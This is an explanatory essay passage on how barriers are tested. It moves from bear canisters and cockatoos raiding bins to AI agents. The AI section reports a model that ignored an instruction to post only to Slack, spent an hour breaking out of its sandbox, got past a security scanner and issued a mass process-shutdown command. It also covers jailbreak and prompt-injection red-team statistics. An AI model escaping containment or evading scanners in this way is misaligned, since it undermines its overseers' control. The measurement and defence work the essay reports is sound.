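| Areas that got new bins | 62 | 45 |
| Areas that didn't | 67 | 94 |
| All four areas | 128 | 139 |

Most of the gap opened because things got worse in the areas without new bins. In the statistical model, the fall in the areas with new bins was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected the reverse. They suspect that too many residents left the new bins unlocked, and that bears learned to forage in the areas with ordinary ones.

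A later study, *Bears avoid residential neighborhoods in response to the experimental reduction* (2025), tracked some of the bears, all adult females, with GPS collars. Between 2013 and 2016, a collared bear's estimated probability of using the areas with new bins fell by about 30%, while the probability for the other areas rose by about 10%. The estimate comes from only seven bears. Three of them were tracked both before the change and for several years after it, but all three shifted in the same direction.

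If the bears moved a few streets away, the 60% exaggerates how much the bins would help a whole city. A bear that raids ten ordinary bins instead of ten locked ones widens the gap between the areas by 20 incidents without changing the total. Across the four areas the total rose slightly, even though the earlier period included 2012, by far the worst year for natural food. On the other hand, if a city gave every home a locking bin, bears would have no ordinary bins nearby to move to, and we can't tell from the experiment what they would do then.

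The share of homes that secured their garbage mattered more than the type of bin they had. On a block where 10% of homes secured it, each home had about an 11% chance of an incident over the summer, compared with about 2% on a block where 90% did. Johnson and colleagues advise cities to aim for at least 60%, because most of the improvement comes before that point.

However, 60% isn't a sharp threshold. In the model, every extra ten percentage points cuts the odds of an incident by about 22%, so going from 60% to 90% roughly halves them. The model also leaves out which side of the city a block was on. Homes in the north had more garages, which made garbage easier to secure, and fewer alleys where bears might find bins. Some of the apparent benefit of locking up garbage may therefore come from living in the north.

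Better latches can make up for some of this carelessness. Durango later switched to bins that lock automatically, and *Bears avoid residential neighborhoods in response to the experimental reduction* gives an unpublished figure of 92% compliance in 2021. Aspen, another Colorado city, required bear-resistant bins by law, but residents regularly locked only 57% of them.

### The Snow Creek bear

At least 30 of the canisters on the Yosemite list disappeared at night after a bear rolled them away. This was especially common along Snow Creek, where canisters ended up in the water or below the nearby cliffs. The park attributed the problem there to one bear.

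In July 2013, a bear took a rented Garcia bear canister from bushes near the creek at about 1:40 a.m. The campers chased the bear off, pushed the canister deeper into the bushes and stayed awake for at least another hour. By morning the canister was gone, and on the way out they found it halfway down the switchbacks, broken and missing its lid. According to Skurka, most of the properly used canisters that broke in Yosemite had also gone over a cliff.

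A canister can go missing without being breached. If it sinks in a creek or floats away, the camper loses the food but the bear may not have eaten any. A canister that bursts on the rocks gives the bear a meal, which changes what it learns.

The certification test could hardly have exposed this weakness. Rolling the canister counts towards the hour of contact, but the enclosure has nothing like a cliff. A long fall damages a canister more than any bear's blow could, and a canister that could survive such a fall might be too heavy to carry.

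One of Skurka's readers wrote that the bear was a female who had learned to roll canisters off cliffs and was teaching her cub. She could have discovered the method by accident, since a bear that bats canisters around on a steep slope will send some over the edge.

The park's solution was to close the area around the creek to campers for part of each year. Another reader camped further on, set his canister in a hollow where it couldn't roll, and put his pots on top as an alarm. No bear disturbed it on either of his two trips, but two trips are too few to show that the hollow helped.

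### Why a few bears cause most of the failures

Of the 199 Yosemite incidents, 142 (71%) happened in four places: Snow Creek, Little Yosemite Valley, the John Muir Trail above that valley, and Lyell Canyon. This is partly because these places are popular. But even if backpackers spent half their nights in the park there, the incident rate per night would be about 2.5 times as high as elsewhere. Skurka points out that the four places attract many beginners, who are more likely to store food badly. Nobody seems to have counted the nights or compared the campers' experience, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the bears.

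A few skilled bears could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 bears each find 20 locked canisters in a summer. Ninety-nine of them open one canister in a thousand, and the last has a trick that works half the time. The 99 ordinary bears will open about two canisters in total, while the skilled one will open ten, or 83% of all those opened. Bears also tend to return to places where they have eaten, so the skilled bear may find more canisters than the others. If it finds 60, it will open 30, or about 94% of the total.

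In the first version of this example, bears open 0.6% of the canisters they come across. That average is six times the actual risk of losing the food for a camper who meets an ordinary bear, and far below the 50% risk for one who meets the skilled bear. A tester who picked six of the 100 bears at random would have only a 6% chance of including the skilled one.

Concentrated failures can be easier to deal with than scattered ones. If one bear has learned to open canisters, closing a single campsite might prevent most of the failures, whereas strengthening the walls of every canister might not stop that bear. Closing the campsite works only as long as other bears don't learn the same technique.

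### A trick that crossed Sydney

Sulphur-crested cockatoos, which are large white parrots, provide a much better record of a method spreading than bears do, although the Sydney household bins they raid are not certified as bear-resistant. The bird prises up the lid with its beak, moves along the rim and flips the lid open. *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture* (Klump, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that residents had noticed this in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by late 2019.

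The researchers asked residents of Sydney and nearby Wollongong whether, where and when they had seen cockatoos open bins, and received 1,396 reports from 478 suburbs. If birds learn the trick from each other, it should appear next in suburbs close to those where birds already know it, whereas distance shouldn't matter if they keep inventing it for themselves. A model that included learning from other birds fitted the reports far better than one without it, and such learning accounted for about 94% of the suburbs where the trick appeared. The model also showed what looked like a separate invention in the far north of the city, which then spread to the suburbs around it.

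The dates record when people noticed the behaviour, and news of it may have spread between neighbouring suburbs. The model allowed for the number of people who replied from each suburb, which partly corrects for this. Differences in the birds' techniques are harder to attribute to reporting. Klump and colleagues filmed 160 successful openings and found that the sequence of movements differed more the further apart the birds were, even after allowing for each bird's own habits.

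Most birds hadn't learned to open the bins. At Stanwell Park, where the researchers had marked more than 90% of the cockatoos, nine of 114 identifiable birds opened bins and another 27 tried and failed. Nearly all the successful birds were male, perhaps because the lids are heavy or because dominant males push others off the bins.

Easier habits can spread much faster. In *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, researchers trained four Sydney cockatoos to eat almonds from coloured shells, then offered the almonds at five neighbouring roosts. Within ten days, 349 birds had learned to eat them, almost all from other birds. This is stronger evidence of social learning than the bin survey because the researchers knew which birds had the habit first.

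But a useful trick doesn't always spread. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* describes cockatoos in western Sydney that drink from public fountains by twisting the handle. Over 44 days at one fountain, 46% of the marked birds succeeded at least once. Nobody appears to have reported the habit anywhere else, although public fountains are common. Their design varies between councils, so a bird that can work one fountain may not be able to work another. Household bins are much more alike, so a method that opens one will probably open thousands.

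Certified canisters have the same drawback as the bins, because a bear will keep meeting the same few latches if canisters are required and only a few models are approved. This happened with Yellow-Yellow and BearVaults in the Adirondacks. If the latches varied more, a bear that learned to open one would be able to open fewer of the canisters it found, though some of the alternatives might be worse.

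### Bricks, sticks and bin locks

Sydney residents have been learning too. They can't simply fasten the lid, because it has to fall open when a garbage truck tips the bin. Klump, Major and colleagues (2022), in *Is bin-opening in cockatoos leading to an innovation arms race with humans?*, suggest that residents and cockatoos may be responding to each other's inventions.

Researchers checked more than 3,000 bins in four suburbs and found that people on the same street tended to use similar protection, according to Science News. Many residents began by putting a brick or stone on the lid, but cockatoos pushed it off. Scientific American's *Cockatoos Work to Outsmart Humans in Escalating Garbage Bin Wars* reports that the most common reason residents gave for changing their method was that cockatoos had beaten the old one. Among residents who had learned a method from someone else, 60% had learned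 it from neighbours.

The evidence so far is stronger for escalation by people than by birds. The researchers saw no cockatoo get into a bin with a more elaborate protection, such as a weight attached to the lid. A bird that pushes a brick off a lid has overcome a defence, but may have needed only strength to do it. Lucy Aplin, the study's senior author, called the evidence for an arms race indirect.

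A trial in Lorne, a seaside town in Victoria, shows that cockatoos can also open a purpose-made latch. Surf Coast Shire Council's *Lorne Cockatoo-proof bin Mechanism Trial* (2023) compared nine devices on 577 bins. One was a commercial latch with a lever that people lift to open the lid, and the council rejected it because the local birds could open it. Straps and oversized lids also failed.

The council preferred two other devices. One holds the lid down with strong springs, and the other is a clip that opens when the truck's arm grips the bin. Of the 73 households that commented on the clip, 63 were positive. A cockatoo can't easily imitate the truck's grip, but the arm needs at least 50 centimetres between bins to release the clip, so people still have to space their bins correctly.

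Cockatoos in Lorne may well have worked out how to open bins independently of those in Sydney. Lorne's council started fitting locks against them in 2016, before the behaviour had spread far in Sydney, although *An arms race over food waste*, a 2022 Conversation article by members of the Sydney team, describes the ability as unique to southern Sydney. If the two groups learned separately, preventing birds in one place from copying each other would not have protected bins in the other.

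### Do bears learn from their mothers?

Bears have fewer chances to copy each other than cockatoos do. Cockatoos feed in flocks, and residents saw several birds at 93% of the bin-openings they reported. Adult bears mostly live alone, so a cub's best chance to copy another bear is while it is with its mother. *Conservation and management of the culture of bears*, a review, concludes that the habit of seeking human food usually passes from mothers to their cubs.

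*Using genetic relatedness to investigate the development of conflict behavior* (2008) tested whether food conditioning runs in families, using 116 black bears from Yosemite and the Lake Tahoe Basin in Nevada. If it did, food-conditioned bears should have been more closely related to each other than to the other bears. Four separate analyses found little sign of this.

Hopkins (2013), in *Use of genetics to investigate socially learned foraging behavior*, compared pairs of bears sampled in Yosemite from 2004 to 2007. He found that bears there ate human food mainly because they had learned to as cubs from their mothers. Some bears seemed to have picked up the habit independently, and he found no support for genetic inheritance.

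The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The earlier one had only nine pairs of mothers and offspring, so even a large difference could easily be due to chance. For example, if four of five offspring of food-conditioned mothers had taken up the habit, but only one of four offspring of other mothers, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. The earlier study also concluded only that social learning or inheritance was not the sole explanation, which is consistent with Hopkins's independent learners.

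Learning is easier to separate from genes in grizzlies, because fathers pass on their genes but don't raise their cubs. A habit that cubs learn should therefore follow their mothers and not their fathers. Morehouse, Graves and colleagues (2016), in *Nature vs. Nurture*, used hair samples to identify 213 grizzlies in south-western Alberta and assign their parents. They compared 76 mother-offspring pairs with 119 father-offspring pairs and concluded that the evidence favoured social learning. The study counted killing livestock and damaging property as "conflict behaviour", as well as taking human food.

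None of these studies tested whether cubs learn how to open a particular latch. A mother could teach her cubs that campsites have food without their learning how she gets into a canister. Cubs that grow up around campsites would still have more chances to work out a latch for themselves, so several bears that use the same trick needn't have copied it from one another.

A trick probably spreads slowly through bear families, because a female can pass it only to the few cubs she raises. The almond habit, by contrast, spread from four cockatoos to 349 in ten days. The maker of a flawed canister may therefore have years to fix it before many bears learn to open it, if somebody reports the first failures.

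### Reports, retests and withdrawn certificates

The Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee (IGBC) asks people to fill in a field failure form if they see a bear-resistant product fail, so that makers can find and correct design faults. If the failures look serious, IGBC can ask the maker to submit the product for another test or withdraw its certificate. Its protocol doesn't state how many failures would justify either step and gives no example of a certificate withdrawn for failing in the field.

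Voluntary reports are a weak way to find problems. In Durango, residents reported trouble with bears to the state wildlife agency, the city and a local charity, but each organisation collected different information and changed its procedures during the study. Johnson and colleagues had to abandon their plan to use the reports. They could measure the effect of the bins only because they had sent people out every week to look for strewn garbage.

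Retesting works best for faults in materials. If the lid hardware on a canister tends to snap, captive bears will probably snap it again. Retesting may miss a learned trick, because the canister can pass again if the test bears don't know it. Testers could check the trick directly, for example by pressing the tab with something shaped like a bear's tooth and seeing whether the lid turns.

Withdrawing a certificate could also do more harm than good if the failures come from one place. New York's advice, which a reader quoted under Skurka's article in 2025, discourages clear plastic canisters in the Eastern High Peaks but describes them as effective elsewhere in the Adirondacks and throughout the Catskills. If IGBC had withdrawn the certificate because of the problem in the High Peaks, campers elsewhere might have lost a canister that worked well for them. This argument is weaker if bears elsewhere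 are likely to discover the same trick.

Containers are unlikely to lose their certification over misuse, because the Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee doesn't consider an unlocked cooler bear-resistant. This is fair to makers, who can't control how customers use their products. But if three in ten owners leave a latch open, as in Durango, the latch has a fault even if no bear has ever forced it open. A programme that treats every unlocked container as the owner's failure will tend to overlook such faults.

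### Why complaints fell in the High Peaks

Despite these failures, New York's canister rule seems to have worked. Complaints about bears in the High Peaks fell from 375 in 2005, when the rule took effect, to 61 in 2008. The state's spokesman, David Winchell, told Adirondack Explorer that the programme had been a big success.

A comparison of two single years is weak evidence. In Durango, strewn-garbage incidents fell from 231 in 2015 to 30 in 2016, an even steeper drop of 87%, although residents had the same kinds of bins in both years. Bears come into towns and campsites more when natural food is scarce, so one good berry or acorn crop can make almost any policy look effective. Governments also tend to introduce rules after things have gone badly. If 2005 was an unusually bad year, complaints would probably have fallen afterwards with or without canisters.

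The number of campers may also have dropped, so complaints per thousand nights of camping would be more informative than the totals. Rangers may have taught people to keep cleaner camps while explaining the new rule. People may also have become less willing to complain, since a camper who lost food without having a canister could now be fined.

That last possibility doesn't fit well with campers without canisters making most of the 61 complaints, since they had the most reason to keep quiet. If nine campers in ten had canisters by then, the rest complained at more than nine times the rate of those who did. Some of that difference may be because people who ignore one rule are careless in other ways, but they would have to be very careless to account for all of it.

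The Wildlife Conservation Society reports a lasting fall of more than 70%, which is hard to attribute to one good year for berries. The canisters probably caused much of the improvement, though the complaint figures can't show how much.

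## AI agents that keep trying

An AI agent doesn't get tired, hungry or bored, yet many agents stop long before their time runs out. How long an agent keeps going depends on how its developer trained it and on the program that runs it. Developers want persistent agents because long tasks need them, but an agent that keeps working on a hard problem may also keep trying to get past a barrier.

### What persistence does for ordinary work

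Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, tested 17 AI models on 36 engineering and research tasks, such as speeding up a search program or training a small language model. Each task began with a version that worked but was slow or otherwise poor, and the agent had between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. It could change the code, run it, measure the result and start again as often as it liked. Hidden tests then scored the final version from 0 (no improvement) to 1. On tasks about speed, 0.5 meant matching a human-written solution. Each model did every task three times, and these are the scores of six of them:

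| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that continued testing, editing and use of the measurements predicted a model's score better than the quality of its first attempt did. Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps per run, compared with 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

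One two-hour task was to speed up a calculation that took about 750 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 got it down to 18 milliseconds in 44 rounds of changing and measuring, over about 40 minutes. An average saving of 8% per round is enough to produce that result, so no single round had to make a large improvement. The human-written solution took 100 milliseconds. Three other models reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and got no further, while Grok 4.20 ran the measuring script once and stopped.

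These are ideal conditions for the repeater, the imaginary searcher that keeps doing whatever seemed to help. Every measurement gives the agent feedback, and the saved code preserves its progress, as on the bicycle lock whose wheels click one at a time. Partial successes also gave the agents reason to continue, whereas a bear gets nothing from an intact canister. AutoLab therefore shows what persistence can achieve on a task that nobody designed to resist it.

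An AI agent can work for a long time and make few attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro often spent most of its time reasoning about what to do next. In 9 of its 12 runs on tasks that involved programming graphics chips, it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out.

Starting again didn't make up for stopping early, either. GPT-5.4's best score out of three runs averaged 0.53, still well below Claude Opus 4.6's average for a single run. Each run began from the original slow version, so any progress from the previous one was lost.

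These are all correlations. Success could lead to persistence as well as the reverse, because a model may be more likely to continue when it keeps finding improvements than when it is stuck. Claude Opus 4.6 may also simply have been the best at engineering.

In a smaller comparison that comes closer to an experiment, Xu and colleagues ran four of the models on 25 of the tasks with different harnesses (the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the results). One harness included instructions to keep improving the first working version, rather than submit it, until the model had used a good part of its time or matched the human-written solution. Compared with the standard harness, MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 0.13, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.03.

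The researchers' explanation is that trial and error lets a weaker model recover what a stronger one gets right in a single pass. But GPT-5.4 was stronger only with a minimal harness, where it scored 0.50 and the other three models scored between 0.21 and 0.27. With the standard harness, it had scored about the same on these tasks as DeepSeek V4 Flash. The harnesses also differed in more than their instructions, and the comparison covered only four models.

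Still, the comparison shows that an agent's persistence depends on the harness as well as the model. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 with the minimal harness, at $0.40 per run, and 0.64 with the one that encouraged it to continue, at $2.05 per run. If an agent stops early when testing a barrier, the result may reflect the harness rather than the barrier.

The rankings are already out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced models several releases newer.

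### A model that spent an hour on its sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that tried to get past a barrier as persistently as the AutoLab agents had tried to improve code. The company was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significantly better way to do it.

The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it and then published the result.

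Earlier models had also tried to submit to GitHub, but they gave up when the sandbox stopped them. The tendency to break the instruction therefore predated the new model, and the flaw presumably did too. The sandbox had looked sound because no earlier model had tried long enough to find the flaw. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence. This is plausible, but the new model was probably also better at finding flaws, and OpenAI doesn't report how long the earlier models tried.

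OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it. One of these, by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the contest, credits OpenAI's model for the idea. A faster way to train a small model is fairly harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back something more dangerous either.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions it couldn't see, and it tried to retrieve them from the computers that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then got past the scanner, and it said openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it intended to do so.

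OpenAI's existing tests missed this behaviour partly because the company had designed them for shorter tasks. Its safety controls also assessed one action at a time, and each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence wasn't.

Forgetting may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so the model could forget a rule given at the start but keep pursuing its goal. The company trained the model to remember better, and reports that this kept it within its instructions for longer.

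After pausing access, OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

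That judgement is a little generous, because one of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to shut down. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no counts from the replay, so it's hard to tell how much better the safeguards are. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account and had seen no serious circumvention in that time.

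### Tests shorter than the adversary's patience

Suppose an agent needs an hour on average to find a flaw in its sandbox, with the same chance of finding it in every minute. A ten-minute test would expose the flaw 15% of the time, an hour-long test 63%, and a three-hour test 95%.

Under that assumption, testers could replace one three-hour test with eighteen ten-minute ones. They couldn't if the agent's progress depends on what it learned earlier in the same test. If the agent first needs 40 minutes to learn how the sandbox works, even a thousand ten-minute tests, almost a week of testing, would miss the flaw. An hour of contact time shared among twelve bears has the same weakness.

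A long test doesn't help if the agent stops trying to escape early. A developer who reports that a sandbox held for 12 hours may be counting 11 hours in which the agent was no longer trying. A report would be more informative if it counted only the time the agent spent trying, as contact time does for animals, and recorded whether the agent stopped by itself or ran out of time.

Grizzlies' patience probably changes little from one generation to the next, so IGBC can use the same one-hour test for decades. AI developers have no test length they can rely on in this way. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they reached the sandbox's limits, but the next one spent an hour trying to get past them. A test long enough for one model may therefore be far too short to show much about whether a sandbox will contain its successor.

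### Safeguards measured in hours and dollars

AI companies also build barriers against their own users. A model's *safeguards*, which stop it from helping with things like making weapons, include training it to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors. Here the adversary is a user, or a program the user runs, and the model is behind the barrier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks AI models' safeguards with the developers' permission, a practice called red-teaming. Its testers look for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes to get biological misuse information from the first model and over seven hours from the second.

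The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its results are therefore more like the burglary ratings on safes than IGBC's pass mark. They measure how much work it takes an expert to get in, on the assumption that one eventually will.

The second model was probably stronger, but the 42-fold difference between the two measurements is an imprecise estimate of how much stronger. If the time to a jailbreak follows the constant-rate rule, two equally strong models would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 2% of the time. Under the same rule, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls the time his team needs to find a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025.

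The two times also measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the effort of discovering it. In the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. People can learn attacks from each other, as cockatoos learn tricks, so if somebody published this one, the next person might need only minutes against the same model.

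When the institute reports a jailbreak, a company that runs the model on its own computers can fix the model for all users at once, whereas BearVault couldn't change the lids that campers already owned. Models whose files anyone can download are more like canisters, because the developer can't fix the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards from those copies cheaply.

The time it takes to break a model's safeguards depends on the type of request, because the safeguards are much stronger in some areas than in others. Davies reports that one model's safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

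More capable models don't seem to be much harder to break. UK AISI found that in data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to companies' deliberate work on safeguards. He also expects attacks to become more sophisticated, which would make the times hard to compare across years, just as the test bears' growing skill makes canister results hard to compare.

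The figures from 2026 fit that expectation. The institute's red team broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips from it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. This doesn't mean that safeguards had got worse since the seven-hour result, which concerned biology rather than hacking. In a demonstration for the reporters, the team used a program that sent another AI system thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe for a lethal mixture, so persisting took little human effort.

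FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of that kind of persistence. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, using a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques. The estimate is how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry.

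Grok 4.5 cost $58 to jailbreak across all the fields and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok.

The $14,000 is a lower limit, just as an hour without a breach gives a lower limit on a canister's mean time to breach. It applies only to an attacker using the same toolkit. FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety" and adds that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Other researchers did find a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that yielded help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The two results are compatible because a different method can find jailbreaks that the first search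 missed.

One advantage of dollars over expert hours as a unit is that anyone with the toolkit can repeat the measurement. But the dollar figure will fall as computing gets cheaper, even if the safeguards stay the same.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The most direct data on persistence come from tests of *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. The attacker can send as many emails as they like, so a developer needs to know what happens after many attempts.

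Few developers publish how often prompt injection succeeds over repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared four companies' documents in spring 2026 and listed only Anthropic as reporting success rates for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single prompt injection score, and Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini models.

Figures exist for some rival models anyway, because the security company Gray Swan tests them alongside Anthropic's. The table compares the measured rates with those the repeated-trials formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's testing and safety, and the rest come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude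 Fable 5.1.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

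The rows shouldn't be used to rank the models, because Gray Swan changed the attacks between tests. Claude Opus 5 appears in both system cards. Its rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, by which time Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

The formula overestimates success for every model except Claude Fable 5.1. The scenarios aren't all equally vulnerable, so success rises more slowly with repeated attempts, as it did with the mixture of weak and strong containers.

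The match for Claude Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only five of 7,124 attempts succeeded. When successes are this rare, the chance of at least one success rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts, whatever the mixture of scenarios. The test would need to run much longer before the measured rate could fall visibly below the prediction.

The gap can become very large. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts a 98% chance of at least one success after 20 attempts. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so every attempt failed in about a fifth of cases. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

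An average over attempts can also make a system look safer than it is. In a test of Claude Sonnet 5 on coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.3% of the attempts succeeded. Those successes breached seven scenarios, or 17.5%. The second figure is more relevant to a company that uses the agent in one of those seven ways.

### When success follows a power law

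Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the slowdown arises. They used data from repeated attempts to get AI models to answer 159 harmful requests, and from models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The repeated-trials formula held for each individual request or problem. The chance that every attempt had failed shrank very fast, by a constant factor with each attempt.

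For most models, the average over all the requests behaved differently. The share of requests that had not yet given way after k attempts fell roughly as k^(−b), where b is a constant. This is a *power law*. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share that still holds. (Strictly, the law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same thing once most requests have given way.)

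This happens because the hardest requests dominate the average after many attempts. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. After k attempts, nearly all the requests with p well above 1/k have been met at least once, so those that have failed every time mostly have p below about 1/k. If the share of requests with p below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^b, the share that have failed every time falls as k^(−b).

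Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, independent attempts produce a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The smaller b is, the more requests are nearly impossible, and the more slowly the average success rate improves with further attempts.

The simplest case is one in which p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then

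∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

so b is 1. About 9% of the requests remain after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If p were 0.5 for every request, only 0.1% would remain after 10. The average p is 0.5 in both cases, so a test with one attempt per request couldn't tell them apart.

One model in the data, the small Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts. Because none was nearly impossible, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. A curve that flattens is thus a sign that some parts of a barrier are much stronger than others.

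Claude Opus 4.5's figures come fairly close to a power law. The negative logarithm of the attackers' success rate is 3.06 after one attempt, 1.09 after 10 and 0.46 after 100, so it falls by a factor of 2.8 and then 2.4. In an exact power law, the two factors would be equal. If it fell by a factor of 2.4 again, attackers would succeed 82% of the time after 1,000 attempts. Three points are too few to rely on, but 82% is a more believable forecast than the formula's, which is practically 100%.

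Schaeffer and colleagues also propose a better way to forecast. Testers first estimate how p varies across requests, then calculate the average success rate for any number of attempts. In simulated data, this gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages. Testers still have to guess the shape of the curve near zero, because they can't tell from 1,000 failed attempts whether the chance of success is one in 100,000 or zero. A defender therefore can't tell from those failures whether persistence would eventually defeat the barrier.

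A flattening curve is also less reassuring when attackers can choose their target. The power law describes attackers who have to take requests or scenarios as they come, but attackers who can look for the weakest one will find a case where p is high and success comes exponentially fast. FAR.AI similarly points out that someone refused by one model can try another.

### What a better-trained attacker does to the figures

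The attacker in the 40 coding scenarios is a program called Shade. Gray Swan trains it on the scenarios against earlier Claude models and then uses it on newer ones, so it is well practised, like the test bears. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade, the second of which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on, and without the extra safeguard that scans incoming material for hidden instructions.

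| Model | First attacker: attempts that succeeded | First attacker: scenarios breached | Second attacker: attempts that succeeded | Second attacker: scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

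Better training helped the attacker far more than extra attempts could have. The second attacker breached all 40 of Claude Opus 5's scenarios, and more than nine in ten of its individual attempts worked. Claude Opus 5 was the second most resistant of the four models to the first attacker but the least resistant to the second, so a buyer who relied on the first test would have chosen badly if they actually faced the second attacker.

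The results for Claude Fable 5.1 show a weakness in the system around the model. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the second attacker's successes came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a breach, which puts the chance of a breach below about one in 940 per request at 95% confidence. The filter may have passed on the most dangerous requests, so the older model's requests were probably harder to handle safely.

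Scanning for hidden instructions cut the second attacker's success against Claude Fable 5.1 from 56.9% of attempts to 12.8%, but the attacker still breached 36 scenarios, down from 38. When an attacker has 200 attempts, stopping three-quarters of those that would have succeeded hardly changes whether it eventually succeeds.

Anthropic describes the test as much more favourable to attackers than real life. Most attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts increase the risk that somebody notices. That risk can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good. An attacker who would otherwise have a 63% chance of success in 1,000 attempts now has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding.

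A long record of failed attacks is still some evidence that a system is secure. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison discussed a case in which all 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant had failed. If the attempts were independent, the chance that another one like them would work is below about one in 2,000, at 95% confidence. But Willison (2026) points out that a more sophisticated attack could still succeed, and he advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

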